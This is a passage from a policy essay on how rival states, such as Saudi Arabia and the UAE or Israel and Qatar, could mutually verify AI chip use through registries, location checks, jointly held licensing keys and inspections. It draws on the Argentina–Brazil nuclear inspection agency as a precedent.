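Inspectors who count chips also see the power supply, the cooling plant, the guards and perhaps customers' names. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, and it did not let UN weapons inspectors back until late 2002. Saddam had many other reasons to obstruct them, but the reports gave him a good public justification. If Israel had a seat on a body inspecting Qatari data centres,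 or the UAE on one inspecting Saudi ones, the host would suspect the inspectors of spying from the start.

Some methods reveal less than others. A location check that puts a chip within 300 kilometres of Dubai is too imprecise for aiming a missile. A registry can also be checked without disclosing all of it. Each month A could give the agency a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list, a short code that changes if anybody alters an entry. A would keep the list and open only the entries for a building under inspection, and the agency could use the fingerprint to confirm that A had not changed them since submitting it. B would learn that A's records were consistent without learning where A's sites are.

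Members also distrust whoever made the security parts. From the 1950s, dozens of governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it from 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. India and Pakistan were both customers, and buying from a supplier in a neutral country protected neither of them.

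Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexHEGs, that states could review an existing open design line by line or design a new one together. Two blocs that distrust each other could also each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. A state outside both blocs could trust the device as long as it did not expect the blocs to collude. Aarne and Petrie estimate that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

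Another proposal would have an international body take apart a random one in a thousand finished devices. This would give a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 rigged devices slipped into production, but only a 10% chance if a saboteur needed just 100.

This advice suits the United States and China better than the Gulf. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE can make a security processor, so each would depend on foreign engineers to find a backdoor in one.

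### Who holds the keys

Washington, a group of states or nobody could hold the keys that renew A's licences. Whoever holds them would also have power over any hospitals and banks that use A's chips.

If Washington held the keys to disable chips remotely, it could shut down a diverted shipment within days without A's cooperation, but it could also use the keys as leverage in other disputes. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, Washington suspended Ukrainian access to commercial satellite images for several days. Gulf officials would expect similar treatment in a dispute over oil or Yemen, and each rival would lobby Washington to disable the other's chips. A hacker or spy who stole the keys could turn off the chips of a whole region. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers remote disablement possible after more research but politically speculative, because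 many states would refuse it.

Several states could share the power to license chips by requiring more than one of them to sign, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. The number of signatures required matters more than who holds the keys. Suppose the United States, Japan, Norway and rivals A and B each hold a key, and A's chips need a new licence every week. If all five must sign, B can switch off A's chips by doing nothing. Even if no one withholds a signature deliberately, A's chips would stop in 23% of weeks if each holder independently missed one week in twenty. If any three signatures are enough, B cannot stop A's chips alone and A cannot keep them running alone. Accidental stoppages would also fall to about one week in 860.

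Requiring three of five key holders to agree looks sensible, but nobody has built such a system. Its designers would have to settle who replaces a lost key and what happens to member A's chips if a war cuts off two of the holders. The three outside holders would also decide most disputes between A and its rival B, so both would have to trust them.

Without keys, the maker sets a permanent limit at the factory, such as letting a chip connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips. Neither B nor Washington could use such a limit against A. But nobody could correct a mistake or use the limit as a punishment, and better algorithms would let owners do more within it each year.

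For a pair such as Israel and Qatar, a fixed limit combined with location checks is probably the most that both would accept. Members could then penalize a violator only through its next chip order, as they do now. Members who still wanted a way to shut chips off would do better with jointly held keys, as long as they used them only to disable chips that had left their registered country. This would not threaten any member's hospitals, because chips that stayed in their registered country would not be disabled.

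### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

The most encouraging precedent comes from Argentina and Brazil. In the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes, and neither would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to states without nuclear weapons. Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The Brazilian armed forces ran a parallel programme outside international inspection, and the air force dug a deep shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, that was suitable for a nuclear test.

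Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence for more than a century, and their armies planned for war with each other. Their most serious dispute was over dams on the Paraná river, where Argentina feared that Brazil's Itaipu project would harm its own plans downstream. The two countries and Paraguay settled the dispute in 1979. The next year Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation, and during the Falklands War in 1982 Brazil represented Argentina's interests in London.

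In 1983 Argentina told Brazil's president about the Pilcaniyeu plant before announcing it to the world. Civilian presidents then took office, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina that December and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. Both wanted to control their armed forces better and spend less on the rivalry. In November 1985 they met at the border and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. Although no treaty required either country to open its sites, Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in 1987 and Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment site at Aramar in 1988.

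Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed the Cachimbo shaft in September 1990. That November he and Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, agreed on a common system for accounting for nuclear material. In July 1991 their governments signed a treaty in Guadalajara that banned nuclear explosives in both countries and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency began inspections in 1992.

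ABACC is a small agency based in Rio de Janeiro, with two commissioners each from Brazil and Argentina. The post of secretary alternates between the two nationalities. Each government declares its nuclear material, and the agency sends inspectors to measure it. Brazilians inspect Argentine sites and Argentines inspect Brazilian ones, so the inspectors are the people with the strongest motive to find a discrepancy. If one country seriously breaks the treaty, the other may suspend or end it and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

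In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil and ABACC, their joint inspection agency, signed an agreement with the IAEA, which makes its own checks at the same sites. The IAEA, as an outsider, could therefore tell a real discrepancy from a false accusation. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

Secrecy still caused trouble in 2004, when Brazil used screens to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying that it was protecting its own technology. Brazil and the IAEA agreed to a compromise that let inspectors check the piping and the material going in and out without a full view of the machines. Data centre inspectors could similarly measure electricity and network traffic without seeing a customer's code. The analogy is imperfect because inspectors can compare the uranium entering and leaving a plant, but a chip leaves no similar trace of what it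 has computed.

Several conditions made the agency possible, and the present pairs meet few of them.

| Condition in 1991 | Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Israel and Qatar | Greece and Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had settled their main dispute | No, though they coordinate again in Yemen | No | No |
| They had not fought for over a century | Saudi strike on Emirati-linked cargo, 2025 | Israeli strike on Doha, 2025 | No war since 1974 |
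| Their programmes were comparable | Similar ambitions, unequal legal status | Israel is well ahead | Turkey is larger, Greece is in Pax Silica |
| Both wanted to avoid outside control | Partly | No | Hardly, since neither needs a chip licence |
| Leaders had begun with voluntary visits | No public sign for data centres | No | Not for data centres |

Argentina and Brazil also owned their nuclear programmes and could decide whom to admit, whereas Gulf states run American chips under American terms, often in buildings that American companies operate. This weakens the case for a joint agency, because Washington can collect much of the information itself. Gulf states also lack the pride that Argentina and Brazil took in checking each other's home-grown technology without supervision from the great powers.

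Saudi Arabia and the UAE come closest to being a workable pair for mutual inspection. If Washington offered them faster approvals in return, both would benefit, as Argentina and Brazil did when suppliers became more willing to sell them nuclear technology. The two Gulf states could begin with one commercial data centre each and no military sites. Greece and Turkey have longer experience of managing incidents, including a military hotline agreed through NATO in 2020, but they have no chip dispute for inspections to settle. Israel and Qatar would realistically need inspectors from a third country.

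### What no check can settle

In the dispute between A and B, a registry, a surprise visit and location checks could together show whether the 2,000 chips are still in A. They could probably also show whether A's data centre has run a very large training job. That would settle most of B's original accusation.

B might still not feel safe. Inspectors can confirm that a hall serves banks today, but they cannot detect whether A's government plans to use it for its air force in a crisis. They also cannot track where the results of a computation go. A list of a thousand targets fits in an email, and A could send it to an armed group in a neighbouring country without moving any chips. The proxy forces in Yemen and Sudan make this a real concern in the Gulf.

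A government can also take over a site. If A sent soldiers into an American-run data centre, the usage reports would stop and the inspectors would leave. The chips might still pass location checks, and A could keep using them unless somebody held a shut-off key.

Iraq planned something like this with nuclear fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, its government began a secret crash programme to make a bomb from the uranium in research reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. Inspectors found all the fuel in place that November, and the bombing that began in January 1991 stopped the Iraqis before they moved it.
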